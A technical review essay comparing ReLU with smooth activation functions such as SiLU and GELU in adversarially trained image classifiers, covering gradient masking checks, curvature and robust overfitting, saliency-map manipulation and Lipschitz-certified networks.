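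More computation did not make up for ReLU's poor gradient as well as a smooth gradient did. Training with two PGD steps instead of one doubled the computation needed for the attack, but raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.1. Training for 200 passes through the data instead of 100 raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8. Two steps is still a weak attack, however, so these results don't show what training with ten would do.

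### Replacing the function itself

Using parametric softplus in the forward pass as well as the backward pass raised robust accuracy from 36.9% to 38.7%. This was the smallest gain among the smooth functions tested. SiLU gave the largest gain, reaching 42.3% robust accuracy and 69.7% clean accuracy, which are 9.3 and 0.9 points above the ReLU baseline.

SiLU differs from ReLU in more than smoothness, since it also gives nonzero outputs for negative inputs. Xie and colleagues therefore designed a control, SmoothReLU, which is exactly zero for all negative inputs:

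$$\text{SmoothReLU}(x)=\begin{cases}x-\frac1\alpha\ln(\alpha x+1) & \text{if } x\ge 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For positive inputs, SmoothReLU's slope is $\alpha x/(1+\alpha x)$, which rises smoothly from 0 towards 1. Each layer learns its own $\alpha$, starting from 400. At that value the slope already reaches 0.8 at $x=0.01$, so the function starts out very close to ReLU. SmoothReLU still reached 40.3% robust accuracy, 7.3 points above ReLU, compared with SiLU's gain of 9.3 points. Its clean accuracy was 69.4%. Because SmoothReLU outputs zero for negative inputs, as ReLU does, most of the gain does not depend on them. However, SmoothReLU has a learned parameter that ReLU lacks, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

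A second control added a jump in slope to a smooth function. ELU returns $x$ for positive inputs and $\alpha(e^x-1)$ for negative ones, so its slope is $\alpha$ just below zero and 1 just above. With $\alpha=1$ it is smooth, and robust accuracy was 41.1%. With $\alpha=2$ the slope drops from 2 to 1 at zero, and robust accuracy fell to 33.2%, about the same as with ReLU. CELU replaces $e^x$ with $e^{x/\alpha}$, which removes the jump for every $\alpha$, and its robust accuracy was only half a point lower at $\alpha=2$ than at $\alpha=1$. Both functions level off at −2 when $\alpha=2$, so the range of their outputs cannot explain the difference. This is probably the paper's best evidence that the jump matters.

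The advantage remained in larger networks. A ResNet-152 with ReLU, three times as deep as ResNet-50, reached 39.4%, which was below the ResNet-50 with SiLU. In a network that was deeper and wider and took larger images, SiLU reached 51.2% and ReLU 46.3%.

Xie and colleagues' best model was EfficientNet-L1, a very large convolutional network, with SiLU and several improvements to training. It had 82.2% clean and 58.6% robust accuracy, compared with 72.7% and 47.0% for the previous record. This margin is poor evidence against ReLU because the earlier model already used a smooth activation, softplus, and was a much smaller network, ResNet-152.

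The improvement is also "for free" only relative to a baseline that has already lost clean accuracy to adversarial training. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had 76.8% clean accuracy, 7.1 points more than the adversarially trained SiLU version. For EfficientNet-L1, the drop was only 1.9 points, from 84.1%.

In some applications, adversarial training harms ordinary performance too much to justify the gain in robustness. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, trained 456 models for three robot tasks with several recent improvements, including SiLU. The harm to ordinary performance still outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. In their driving simulations, cars controlled by SiLU networks left the road more often than those controlled by the alternatives.

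### Why this is not gradient masking

Unlike a defence that masks gradients, a smooth activation improves the gradients available to attackers as well as those used in training. In the backward-pass experiment, all four networks use ReLU after training, so an attacker faces the same activation function in each. Masking by that function therefore cannot explain the gap between the 33.0% and 36.9% networks, which must come from their weights.

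Xie and colleagues also ran some of the standard checks for gradient masking on their SiLU ResNet-50. Robust accuracy fell as they added attack steps, from 48.7% after 5 steps to 43.7% after 10, 42.7% after 50 and 42.3% after 200. Doubling the perturbation limit to 8/255 lowered robust accuracy by more than 25 points, and at 16/255 the attack always succeeded.

However, all of these checks used PGD. Xie and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on CIFAR-10, which has small images. There, softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points, but SiLU did worse than ReLU. They released their ImageNet models so that others could test them, but there appears to be no published AutoAttack result for these models.

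The closest substitute is Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, which shares two authors with the earlier paper and trains ResNet-50 in much the same way. Other researchers had reported that transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks such as ResNet. Bai and colleagues objected that these comparisons used networks of different sizes and different training procedures. They compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size and accuracy, and trained both against one-step PGD. The transformer was clearly more robust. They then tried giving ResNet-50 parts of the transformer's recipe. Its optimiser made training collapse and its heavy data augmentation made training unstable, but its activation function, GELU, closed the gap:

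| Network | Activation | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

GELU's advantage over ReLU grew from 8.0 points under PGD to 9.1 under AutoAttack. An advantage that came from gradient masking would normally shrink under the stronger test, as k-WTA's did. Masking can still inflate an AutoAttack score by a few points, as it did with MeanSparse, but GELU's gain is much larger, and GELU has no flat region around the most common values to cause such masking.

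In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) retested the GELU network with AutoAttack on 1,000 images and measured 36.7% robust accuracy. They also trained their own GELU ResNet-50 against two-step PGD, and it scored the same.

These figures suggest that Xie and colleagues' absolute numbers are somewhat too high. Bai and colleagues' GELU network scored 4.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. A similar drop would put EfficientNet-L1 at about 54% instead of 58.6%, but this is only a guess, since the two networks are very different.

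A smooth activation function does not protect a network that has had no adversarial training. When Bai and colleagues trained a ReLU ResNet-50 and a GELU transformer in the standard way, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of both to 0%. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) similarly found that in networks that rate image quality, smooth activations were a weak defence by themselves but sometimes helped when combined with training-based defences.

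### Later tests on ImageNet

Two independent research groups later isolated the effect of the activation function on ImageNet, and both found smaller gains than the original paper. Croce and Hein changed a ResNet-50 step by step into ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers. Replacing ReLU with GELU in the original ResNet-50 raised robust accuracy from 28.1% to 29.6%, or 15 of the 1,000 images they tested. The gain was much larger in a ResNet-50 with a patchified stem, a first layer that cuts the image into separate patches. GELU raised that network's robust accuracy from 27.4% to 33.4% and its clean accuracy from 61.4% to 64.4%.

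They also measured robustness to perturbations of bounded Euclidean length ($p=2$), which the networks had not been trained against. Replacing ReLU with GELU lowered this robustness from 16.7% to 13.6% in the plain ResNet-50 but raised it from 35.4% to 37.6% in the version with the patchified stem. Whether a smooth activation helps, and against which attacks, therefore depends on the rest of the network.

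*Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested five replacements for ReLU in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. GELU added 2.5 points of robust accuracy and SiLU 3.5, and both also raised clean accuracy. Parametric ReLU, which learns a slope for negative inputs but keeps the corner at zero, gave no improvement. This agrees with the SmoothReLU control in showing that responding to negative inputs is not what helps. Versions of SiLU with learned parameters did worse than plain SiLU. When Peng and colleagues added SiLU last, after changing the network's depth, width, first layer and blocks, it still added 3.2 points. They trained each network in this sequence three times, and the standard deviation was only 0.2 to 0.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain.

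| Source | Network | Test attack | Robust accuracy with ReLU | With a smooth function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 200-step PGD | 33.0% | 42.3% (SiLU) |
| Bai and colleagues | ResNet-50 | AutoAttack | 26.4% | 35.5% (GELU) |
| Croce and Hein | ResNet-50 | AutoAttack's two PGD variants | 28.1% | 29.6% (GELU) |
| Croce and Hein | ResNet-50, patchified stem | AutoAttack's two PGD variants | 27.4% | 33.4% (GELU) |
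| Peng and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 10-step PGD | 30.6% | 34.1% (SiLU) |
| Peng and colleagues | ResNet-50, other parts improved | 10-step PGD | 36.4% | 39.7% (SiLU) |

Every row shows a gain, but the size ranges from 1.5 to 9.3 points. Training time may account for part of the spread. Croce and Hein's training runs in these comparisons started from an ordinarily trained network and lasted 16 passes through the data, while those in the two papers with the largest gains lasted 100.

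Every comparison in the table also used a one-step attack in training. The jump in ReLU's gradient should harm a one-step attack most, because an attack with more steps can correct a bad first step. The improvement in weight updates accounted for the larger part of the effect in the backward-pass experiment and might well persist under a stronger training attack, but none of these ImageNet experiments tests this.

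Experiments on small images are less consistent. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that SiLU performed best, but that smoothness in general had no reliable benefit. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found a benefit mainly under more advanced training methods. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) attribute the effect to how sharply the function bends. ReLU performed best of eleven functions in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025), though that comparison relied on the one-step FGSM attack.

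For large image classifiers, the choice has become less pressing because newer designs already use GELU, for reasons other than robustness. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), which introduced ConvNeXt, replaced ReLU with GELU to match transformers and found that ordinary accuracy stayed at 80.6%. Three of the four high-performing robust classifiers selected for the experiments in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) belong to the ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin families, which use GELU by default.

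Recent gains have come from other parts of the training procedure. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) raised the robust accuracy of a small ConvNeXt under AutoAttack from 37.1% to 48.6% without changing its activation function. They started from an ordinarily trained network, used heavier data augmentation and trained for longer. This gain of 11.5 points is larger than any reported from replacing ReLU on ImageNet. Their best large model reached 56.3%. No ImageNet-scale experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared ReLU with a smooth function under this kind of training, so it is unknown how much the choice still matters there.

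## How sharply the activation bends, and what that does to robustness

Smoothness is a matter of degree. Parametric softplus has a continuous slope at every setting of $\alpha$, but at $\alpha=1000$ it is almost indistinguishable from ReLU, so a large difference between the two functions must come from how sharply each one bends. Curvature, the largest absolute value of the second derivative, measures this sharpness. Studies on small images have seemingly conflicting results about curvature. One supports low values, and another supports values roughly ten times higher than those of the usual smooth functions.

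### Where the second derivative enters

Take a network with one hidden layer and a single output score, which chooses one class when the score is negative and another when it is positive:

$$f(x)=\sum_i u_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x).$$

Differentiating once gives the gradient. Differentiating again gives the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input:

$$\nabla f(x)=\sum_i u_i\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x)\,w_i,\qquad H(x)=\sum_i u_i\,\sigma''(w_i\cdot x)\,w_iw_i^\top.$$

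The Hessian $H$ measures how fast the gradient changes as the input moves. The activation's second derivative multiplies every term of $H$. If that derivative is at most $\kappa$ in magnitude, no eigenvalue of $H$ can exceed $\kappa\sum_i|u_i|\,\|w_i\|^2$ in magnitude.

Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, used this relation to argue that low curvature should make a network harder to attack. Suppose the score is −1 and the attacker wants to raise it to 0. If it rises in a straight line with slope 1, the attacker has to move the input by a distance of 1. If it also bends upwards with a second derivative of 4, a move of length $t$ raises it by $t+2t^2$, and a distance of 0.5 is enough. With a second derivative of 12, the distance falls to a third. In general, for a score of $-c$, a gradient of length $g$ and a largest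 eigenvalue $\nu$, the smallest successful perturbation satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_2\ge\frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{g^2}}-1\right),$$

provided that a second-order approximation describes the score well. The right-hand side shrinks as $\nu$ grows, if $g$ and $c$ stay the same. Singla and colleagues also measured the largest eigenvalue in trained ResNet-18 networks and found that it was indeed larger for activation functions with higher curvature.

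Several common functions have the form $x\cdot q(x)$, and their second derivative at zero is $2q'(0)$. For SiLU, $q$ is the sigmoid, with slope 0.25 at zero, so the curvature is 0.5. For GELU, $q$ is $\Phi$, with slope 0.399, so the curvature is about 0.8. For $x\tanh(x)$, also known as LiSHT, the slope is 1 and the curvature is 2. All three bend most sharply at zero. Parametric softplus has curvature $\alpha/4$. As this curvature goes to infinity, the function approaches ReLU, which has no second derivative at its corner.

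A network can undo a change of curvature through its weights. Because

$$x\cdot\text{sigmoid}(\alpha x)=\frac1\alpha\,\text{SiLU}(\alpha x),$$

a network that uses this function with $\alpha=10$ computes exactly what a SiLU network computes if the SiLU neurons have incoming weights ten times as large and outgoing weights ten times as small. Every member of the family can therefore represent the same functions. Curvature can only matter through training, where the initial weights, the learning rate and any penalty on large weights influence how sharp a bend the network ends up using.

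### Robust overfitting

An ordinary network can usually train for a very long time without losing test accuracy. In adversarial training, however, robust accuracy starts to fall on the test images after a certain point while it keeps rising on the training images, an effect called robust overfitting. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed this on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for perturbation limits with both $p=\infty$ and $p=2$.

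The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point in training when robust accuracy on held-out images was highest. Early stopping alone matched the gains of almost all the recent improvements to adversarial training that Rice and colleagues examined. Clean accuracy is often still rising at that point, so stopping early can sacrifice some of it.

Singla and colleagues asked whether the activation function affects robust overfitting. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, using ten-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255, a much stronger training attack than the single-step one in the ImageNet experiments. They tested the model with 20 PGD steps and five restarts.

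| Activation | Curvature | Robust accuracy on training images, end of training | On test images, end of training | Gap (points) | On test images, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x\tanh(x)$ | 2 | 92.27% | 47.21% | 45.1 | 50.31% |
| ReLU | not defined | 82.46% | 49.25% | 33.2 | 51.06% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 65.45% | 49.31% | 16.1 | 50.15% |
| Mish | 0.64 | 57.00% | 49.18% | 7.8 | 49.62% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 56.15% | 48.91% | 7.2 | 49.41% |

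(Mish is another smooth function, $x\tanh(\ln(1+e^x))$. Its curvature here is the value at zero.)

The gap between training and test robust accuracy shrank from 33.2 points with ReLU to 7.2 with SiLU, almost entirely because the SiLU network classified far fewer of its training images correctly under attack. Its robust accuracy on test images was also slightly lower than ReLU's. With early stopping, ReLU had the best robust accuracy in the table and SiLU the worst. On CIFAR-10, low curvature reduced overfitting mainly by making the network fit its training data less well.

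These results also count against the simple argument from the Hessian, because the network with the highest curvature was by far the most robust on its training images. The bound assumes the gradient and the margin $c$ stay fixed, but adversarial training can change both to compensate for a sharper activation.

Low curvature was more useful on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and far fewer images of each. ReLU's robust accuracy on this dataset fell from 25.91% at its best to 18.81% at the end of training, while SiLU's fell only from 25.82% to 24.29%. Using SiLU instead of ReLU would therefore add 5.5 points of robust accuracy for a developer who trains to the end. With early stopping, it would add about one point of clean accuracy but no robust accuracy.

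LeakyReLU showed the same regularizing effect, although it isn't smooth. It multiplies negative inputs by a constant $k$ instead of setting them to zero, so its slope jumps by $1-k$ at zero. Singla and colleagues treated the size of this jump as an approximate curvature. The gap was only 4.0 points with $k=0.5$, compared with 33.0 with $k=0$ (ReLU) and 37.7 with $k=-0.2$. Robust test accuracy at the end of training stayed between 48.2% and 49.6% across these values of $k$.

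However, the size of the jump is the total change in slope, while curvature measures how abruptly the slope changes. Abruptness matters, because the gap for $x\cdot\text{sigmoid}(\alpha x)$ grew from 1.8 points at $\alpha=0.5$ to 38.6 at $\alpha=10$, even though the slope goes from 0 to 1 overall at every $\alpha$. The total change appears to matter too. The functions $x\cdot\text{sigmoid}(4x)$ and $x\tanh(x)$ both have a curvature of 2, but the slope of $x\tanh(x)$ changes twice as much overall, from −1 to 1, and its gap was 45.1 points, compared with 33.1 for $x\cdot\text{sigmoid}(4x)$. Curvature alone is therefore a reliable guide to overfitting only among functions of similar shape.

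The benefit also shrank in larger networks. Singla and colleagues trained WideResNets, a family of networks with adjustable width, to completion with ReLU and SiLU. A SiLU network with a width factor of 4 matched a ReLU network with a width factor of 15, but the two functions performed equally well at the largest widths.

### A peak at curvature 4 to 10

Yu and colleagues varied curvature much more widely in their March 2026 study. They started from parametric softplus and repeatedly applied one operation, which differentiates the function and multiplies the result by $x$. This gives three adjustable functions:

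$$\frac1\alpha\ln(1+e^{\alpha x}),\qquad x\cdot\text{sigmoid}(\alpha x),\qquad x\cdot\frac{d}{dx}\big[x\cdot\text{sigmoid}(\alpha x)\big].$$

Their curvatures are $\alpha/4$, $\alpha/2$ and $\alpha$. If curvature is what matters, the three functions should perform alike when their curvatures are equal, even though this requires a different $\alpha$ for each.

In the main experiment, Yu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with DAJAT, a form of adversarial training with heavier data augmentation, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. The three functions gave clearly different curves when robust accuracy was plotted against $\alpha$, but nearly the same curve when it was plotted against curvature, up to a value of about 15. Robust accuracy rose until the curvature reached about 4, peaked between 4 and 10, and then declined. The peak was in the same range for a WideResNet-28-10,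 for two other adversarial training methods and for CIFAR-100.

At a curvature of 7, the function $x\cdot\text{sigmoid}(\alpha x)$ reached 54.79% robust accuracy, compared with 51.69% for GELU, 51.37% for ReLU and 48.08% for SiLU. Two other functions came within 0.3 points of its robust accuracy. It had the highest clean accuracy in the comparison, at 87.24%, two points above ReLU. In a separate timing test with ordinary training, it took 18% longer than ReLU and used 1.25 GB of memory, compared with 0.73 GB for ReLU.

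Yu and colleagues trained only one network for each setting, and choosing the best of many single runs favours the new functions. Random variation seems too small to explain the whole gain, though. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* repeated one CIFAR-10 training run ten times, and robust accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.23 points. A more serious concern is that all the functions used the same training settings. Larger weights can make SiLU bend more sharply, so settings chosen for SiLU might recover part of the difference.

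Curvature also doesn't explain some of the standard functions' results. ELU, with a curvature of 1, reached 43.11%, well below GELU, whose curvature is 0.8. For negative inputs, ELU levels off at −1, while the adjustable functions return to zero or stay close to it.

To explain the peak, Yu and colleagues turned to a different Hessian, that of the loss with respect to the weights. For the offset $b_i$ of a hidden neuron with input $z_i$, in a network with one hidden layer and the squared loss $L=\frac12(f-y)^2$, the second derivative is

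$$\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial b_i^2}=\big(u_i\sigma'(z_i)\big)^2+(f-y)\,u_i\,\sigma''(z_i).$$

The activation's curvature appears in the last term, which also grows with the error $f-y$, and adversarial training tends to keep this error large. When the second derivatives are large, a small change in the weights raises the loss quickly, and researchers associate such sharp minima with poorer performance on new data. Yu and colleagues found that the overall size of the second derivatives was smallest when the activation's curvature was between 4 and 10.

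This match is suggestive, but they measured it in networks trained without adversarial examples. The formula also doesn't explain why the values rise again below 4. Yu and colleagues attribute that rise to a lack of expressive power, because a gently bending function is nearly a straight line over the inputs it receives. Clean accuracy in ordinary training also fell below 4, as this explanation predicts.

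An earlier study from the same research group, *RCR-AF* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found a similar optimum. It tested parametric softplus with an added limit on its inputs. The best version had $\alpha=36$, and therefore a curvature of 9, and reached 51.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 49.82% for ReLU. The ReLU result was the best of three runs, while the new function had one run per setting. But the limit on the inputs also tightened as $\alpha$ rose, to about ±1.85 at the optimum, so curvature was not the only change.

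### How far the studies agree

Singla and colleagues recommended low curvature, and Yu and colleagues recommend a value about ten times higher. Their CIFAR-10 results conflict less than this suggests. Both studies tested $x\cdot\text{sigmoid}(\alpha x)$, which is SiLU at $\alpha=1$, very nearly GELU at $\alpha=1.7$, and approaches ReLU as $\alpha$ grows:

| Function | Curvature | Singla and colleagues, early stopping, 20-step PGD | Yu and colleagues (2026), AutoAttack |
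|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 0.5 | 49.4% | 48.1% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 50.2% | 51.7% |
| $x\cdot\text{sigmoid}(10x)$ | 5 | 51.4% | no figure given |
| $x\cdot\text{sigmoid}(14x)$ | 7 | not tested | 54.8% |
| ReLU | infinite | 51.1% | 51.4% |

In both columns, robust accuracy rises from SiLU to GELU, is highest for a function with a curvature of 5 or 7, and is lower for ReLU. The studies recommend different things because Singla and colleagues focused on the gap between training and test accuracy, while Yu and colleagues looked at test accuracy itself. Test accuracy is the relevant measure for someone who wants a robust classifier.

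Yu and colleagues found an advantage of 3.4 points over ReLU, but Singla and colleagues found only 0.33, which could easily be chance. Singla and colleagues report the final accuracy of their ReLU network as 49.25% in one table and 49.47% in another, a difference of 0.22 points.

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, also found that a moderately sharp function did best. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy under ten-step PGD of 52.21% for GELU, 53.58% for ReLU and 54.30% for softplus. They took the softplus setting from the ImageNet experiments, where its curvature was 2.5. This is not independent support, however, because Hang Su and Jun Zhu also worked on Yu and colleagues' study.

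Singla and colleagues' results, however, show no steady rise in robustness with curvature. With early stopping on CIFAR-100, they found GELU slightly ahead at 26.3%, ReLU and SiLU at about 25.9%, and $x\tanh(x)$ far behind at 22.5%. This doesn't contradict the peak Yu and colleagues found, because Singla and colleagues tested no activations with curvature between 4 and 10 on that dataset.

*Uncovering the Limits* is harder to reconcile, because SiLU beat ReLU there by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10. The network was a WideResNet-28-10, the same design in which Yu and colleagues found their peak at 4 to 10, so the discrepancy can't be put down to a larger network making up for the poorer fit that comes with low curvature. The training settings differed, which may explain it.

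On ImageNet, SiLU also did better than the sharper parametric softplus in the experiments of Xie and colleagues. Those networks trained against a one-step attack, so a gentle bend may have helped for a reason that matters less with ten steps. None of these studies varied curvature systematically on ImageNet, so the range from 4 to 10 is one research group's finding about small images, not a general rule.

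### Compared with data, size and training settings

Other choices often change robust accuracy by more than the activation function does. The following figures are all for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, measured with AutoAttack or a similarly strong combination of attacks:

| Change | Robust accuracy before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 500,000 images to the training data | 50.80% | 58.41% | *Uncovering the Limits* |
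| Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 | 46.43% | 52.19% | Pang and colleagues |
| Replacing ReLU with a function of curvature 7 | 51.37% | 54.79% | Yu and colleagues (2026) |
| Training against ten PGD steps instead of two | 47.75% | 50.80% | *Uncovering the Limits* |
| Using 46 layers instead of 28, at twice the width | 50.80% | 53.24% | *Uncovering the Limits* |
| Replacing ReLU with softplus in a WideResNet-34-10 | 52.19% | 52.70% | Pang and colleagues |

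The additional images came from a large public collection, and an ordinary classifier labeled them. Averaging the weights over the course of training added another 1.4 points, also more than the 0.8 points from SiLU. *Uncovering the Limits* concluded that "ReLU remains a good choice".

Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, is an especially awkward confounder. Pang and colleagues found three different values of it in the settings of more than twenty published defences. Under ten-step PGD, the choice among these values alone changed robust accuracy by about 7 points, more than most proposed defences gain. A comparison of activation functions with a single value of weight decay may therefore favour whichever function suits that value. Pang and colleagues had to use a tenth of their usual value for ELU and three other functions, which performed much worse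 with the usual one.

*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* chose the weight decay separately for each activation function, and the best value differed between functions. For smooth functions, it was also crucial to exempt the parameters of batch normalization from weight decay. Batch normalization standardizes the inputs to each neuron and then multiplies them by a learned scale. The exemption may matter because, by the scaling identity, a larger scale makes a smooth function bend more sharply, just as a larger $\alpha$ does, and weight decay keeps the scale small. ReLU has the same shape at every scale, so it would not be affected in this way.

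The benefit of smooth activations also depends on network size. Pang and colleagues compared softplus with ReLU using TRADES, a method that penalizes the network when its predictions change under attack. Softplus raised the AutoAttack score by 1.4 points in ResNet-18 and by 0.1 points in WideResNet-34-10, but lowered it by 0.2 points in a WideResNet twice as wide. They concluded that smooth functions help most when a network has too little capacity for adversarial training.

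Even the learning rate can reverse a ranking. In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, ReLU had 67.96% robust accuracy with a fixed learning rate, compared with 49.72% for softplus. When the learning rate fell during training, ReLU dropped to 50.67% and softplus rose to 58.86%. These figures come from tests that used one-step attacks and added random noise to the images, which can disrupt an attack. They are poor estimates of robustness, but they show that a ranking from a single training recipe is unreliable.

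Leaderboards can't separate these influences, because their entries differ in network, data and training at once. The best CIFAR-10 network in *Uncovering the Limits* combined SiLU, a WideResNet-70-16, additional images, TRADES and weight averaging, and reached 65.88% under AutoAttack in 2020. RobustBench lists 73.71% for a later, deeper network, the WideResNet-94-16 on which Amini and colleagues built their strongest MeanSparse model. The gap between the two networks is more than twice the gain that Yu and colleagues report from tuning curvature. It is unclear whether that gain would carry over to networks this strong, since Yu and colleagues' own best result is almost 19 points lower.

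### Saliency maps

Curvature has a more direct effect on one tool of interpretability. A saliency map marks the pixels that most influence a classifier's output, and the simplest kind uses the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ itself. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) describes how to alter an image so that its map resembles any chosen target $h^t$ while the output hardly changes. For a gradient map, the attack looks for an image $x'$ close to $x$ that minimizes

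$$\|\nabla f(x')-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|f(x')-f(x)\|^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the balance between matching the target map and preserving the output.

To follow the slope of the first term, the attacker needs the derivative of a gradient, which is the input Hessian. In a ReLU network the second derivative of the activation is zero everywhere except at the corner, so this slope vanishes and the search has no direction to follow. This is gradient masking again, and it protects the explanation no better than it protected the classification. The attack avoids the problem by replacing ReLU with a sharply bending softplus during the search, then applying the finished image to the original ReLU network. Brendel and Bethge had used a less steep copy of a network in the same way to break saturated sigmoids.

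A gentler softplus can also serve as a defence. For a small change $\delta$ to the image, the map changes by approximately

$$\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\approx H(x)\,\delta,$$

so a smaller Hessian means a steadier map. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that replacing ReLU with softplus made explanations harder to manipulate, and that lower curvature gave more protection. Weight decay helped too, as the formula for the Hessian predicts, because the weights multiply the activation's second derivative. So did a training penalty on the Hessian itself. With all three measures and a softplus of curvature 2.5, maps stayed relatively steady when random noise altered the image, while those of an unprotected ReLU network were noisy and varied strongly.

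The argument from the Hessian works better for saliency maps than it did for classification, because the map is the gradient and the Hessian directly limits how fast the gradient can change. The best curvature may depend on the purpose. Saliency maps became steadily harder to manipulate as curvature fell, but in Yu and colleagues' experiments robust accuracy declined once curvature dropped below about 4.

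## Sorting activations and networks with a guaranteed robustness radius

All the robust accuracy figures so far come from testing networks against attacks, so a better attack could lower any of them. Some researchers instead build networks for which they can prove, for each input, that no attack within a certain distance can change the answer. The proof needs a limit on the size of the gradient, not just on how fast it changes, and ReLU is poorly suited to networks with such a limit.

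### From a Lipschitz constant to a certificate

A function $F$ is $L$-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input:

$$\|F(x')-F(x)\|_2\le L\,\|x'-x\|_2\quad\text{for all }x,x'.$$

The smallest such $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. For a function of one variable, it is the steepest slope. For a linear layer, it is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

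When one layer feeds another, their constants multiply. If $g$ has constant $L_1$ and $f$ has constant $L_2$, then

$$\|f(g(x'))-f(g(x))\|_2\le L_2\|g(x')-g(x)\|_2\le L_2L_1\|x'-x\|_2.$$

A network built from layers with constant 1 therefore has a constant of at most 1, however deep it is.

Suppose $F$ is such a network and returns one score, or logit, per class. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the scores by $d=F(x+\delta)-F(x)$, and the lead of the winning class $y$ over another class $j$ changes by $d_y-d_j$. This difference is the dot product of $d$ with a vector that has one entry of 1 and one of −1, whose length is $\sqrt2$. Hence

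$$|d_y-d_j|\le\sqrt2\,\|d\|_2\le\sqrt2\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) showed in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that if a network has Lipschitz constant $L$ and its highest class score at input $x$ exceeds the second highest by a margin $M(x)$, no perturbation shorter than $M(x)/(\sqrt2L)$ can change the predicted class. For a 1-Lipschitz network, this radius is $M(x)/\sqrt2$.

For example, suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives an image the scores 2.1 for cat, 1.4 for dog and 0.3 for frog. The margin between the top two scores is 0.7, so the guaranteed radius is 0.7/√2 ≈ 0.495. The smallest change that produces a tie lowers the cat score by 0.35 and raises the dog score by 0.35. This moves the scores a distance of 0.495, and because the network is 1-Lipschitz, the image must move at least as far. A single pass through the network gives both the predicted class and the radius.

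Ordinary networks without attention layers are also Lipschitz, but their constants are unknown. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, and multiplying the layers' constants gives a very loose upper bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that for one ordinary network the product was about 40 times too large, which would make every guaranteed radius 40 times too small. A large margin doesn't guarantee robustness either. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots an image for which an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz classifier had a guaranteed radius of 0.24 on the same image.

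Designers therefore control the Lipschitz constant $L$ during training. Some add a penalty that pushes the weight matrices' singular values towards 1, which enforces the limit only approximately. Others compute the weights with a formula that always satisfies the limit, or restrict updates to orthogonal matrices, which preserve length. The loss also has to reward large margins. Tsuzuku and colleagues added $\sqrt2cL$ to the score of every wrong class during training, so that the correct class had to lead by enough to guarantee a radius of $c$.

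### Why ReLU loses slope

In a 1-Lipschitz network, each layer can preserve or shorten the gradient as it passes back to the input, but none can lengthen it. ReLU shortens it whenever a neuron that would pass back part of the gradient is off. If a gradient of (3, 4), with length 5, passes back through two neurons and the second is off, it becomes (3, 0), with length 3. A shorter gradient means the output changes more slowly with the input, which leads to smaller margins and therefore smaller guaranteed radii.

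Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that a network is linear if its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, its weight matrices have singular values of at most 1, and its activation function is elementwise, 1-Lipschitz and never decreasing. The proof starts at the last layer. For the gradient to have length 1, every neuron that affects the output must have slope 1 almost everywhere. Each such neuron therefore acts as a linear function, so the last two layers merge into one. The same argument then applies to the layer before.

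The absolute value has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, and it isn't linear, so no such network can represent it. The formula $\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)=|x|$ uses two layers that each have a norm of $\sqrt2$. The first maps $x$ to $(x,-x)$, and the second adds the two ReLU outputs. Scaling both layers down to norm 1 gives $|x|/2$, which has half the slope.

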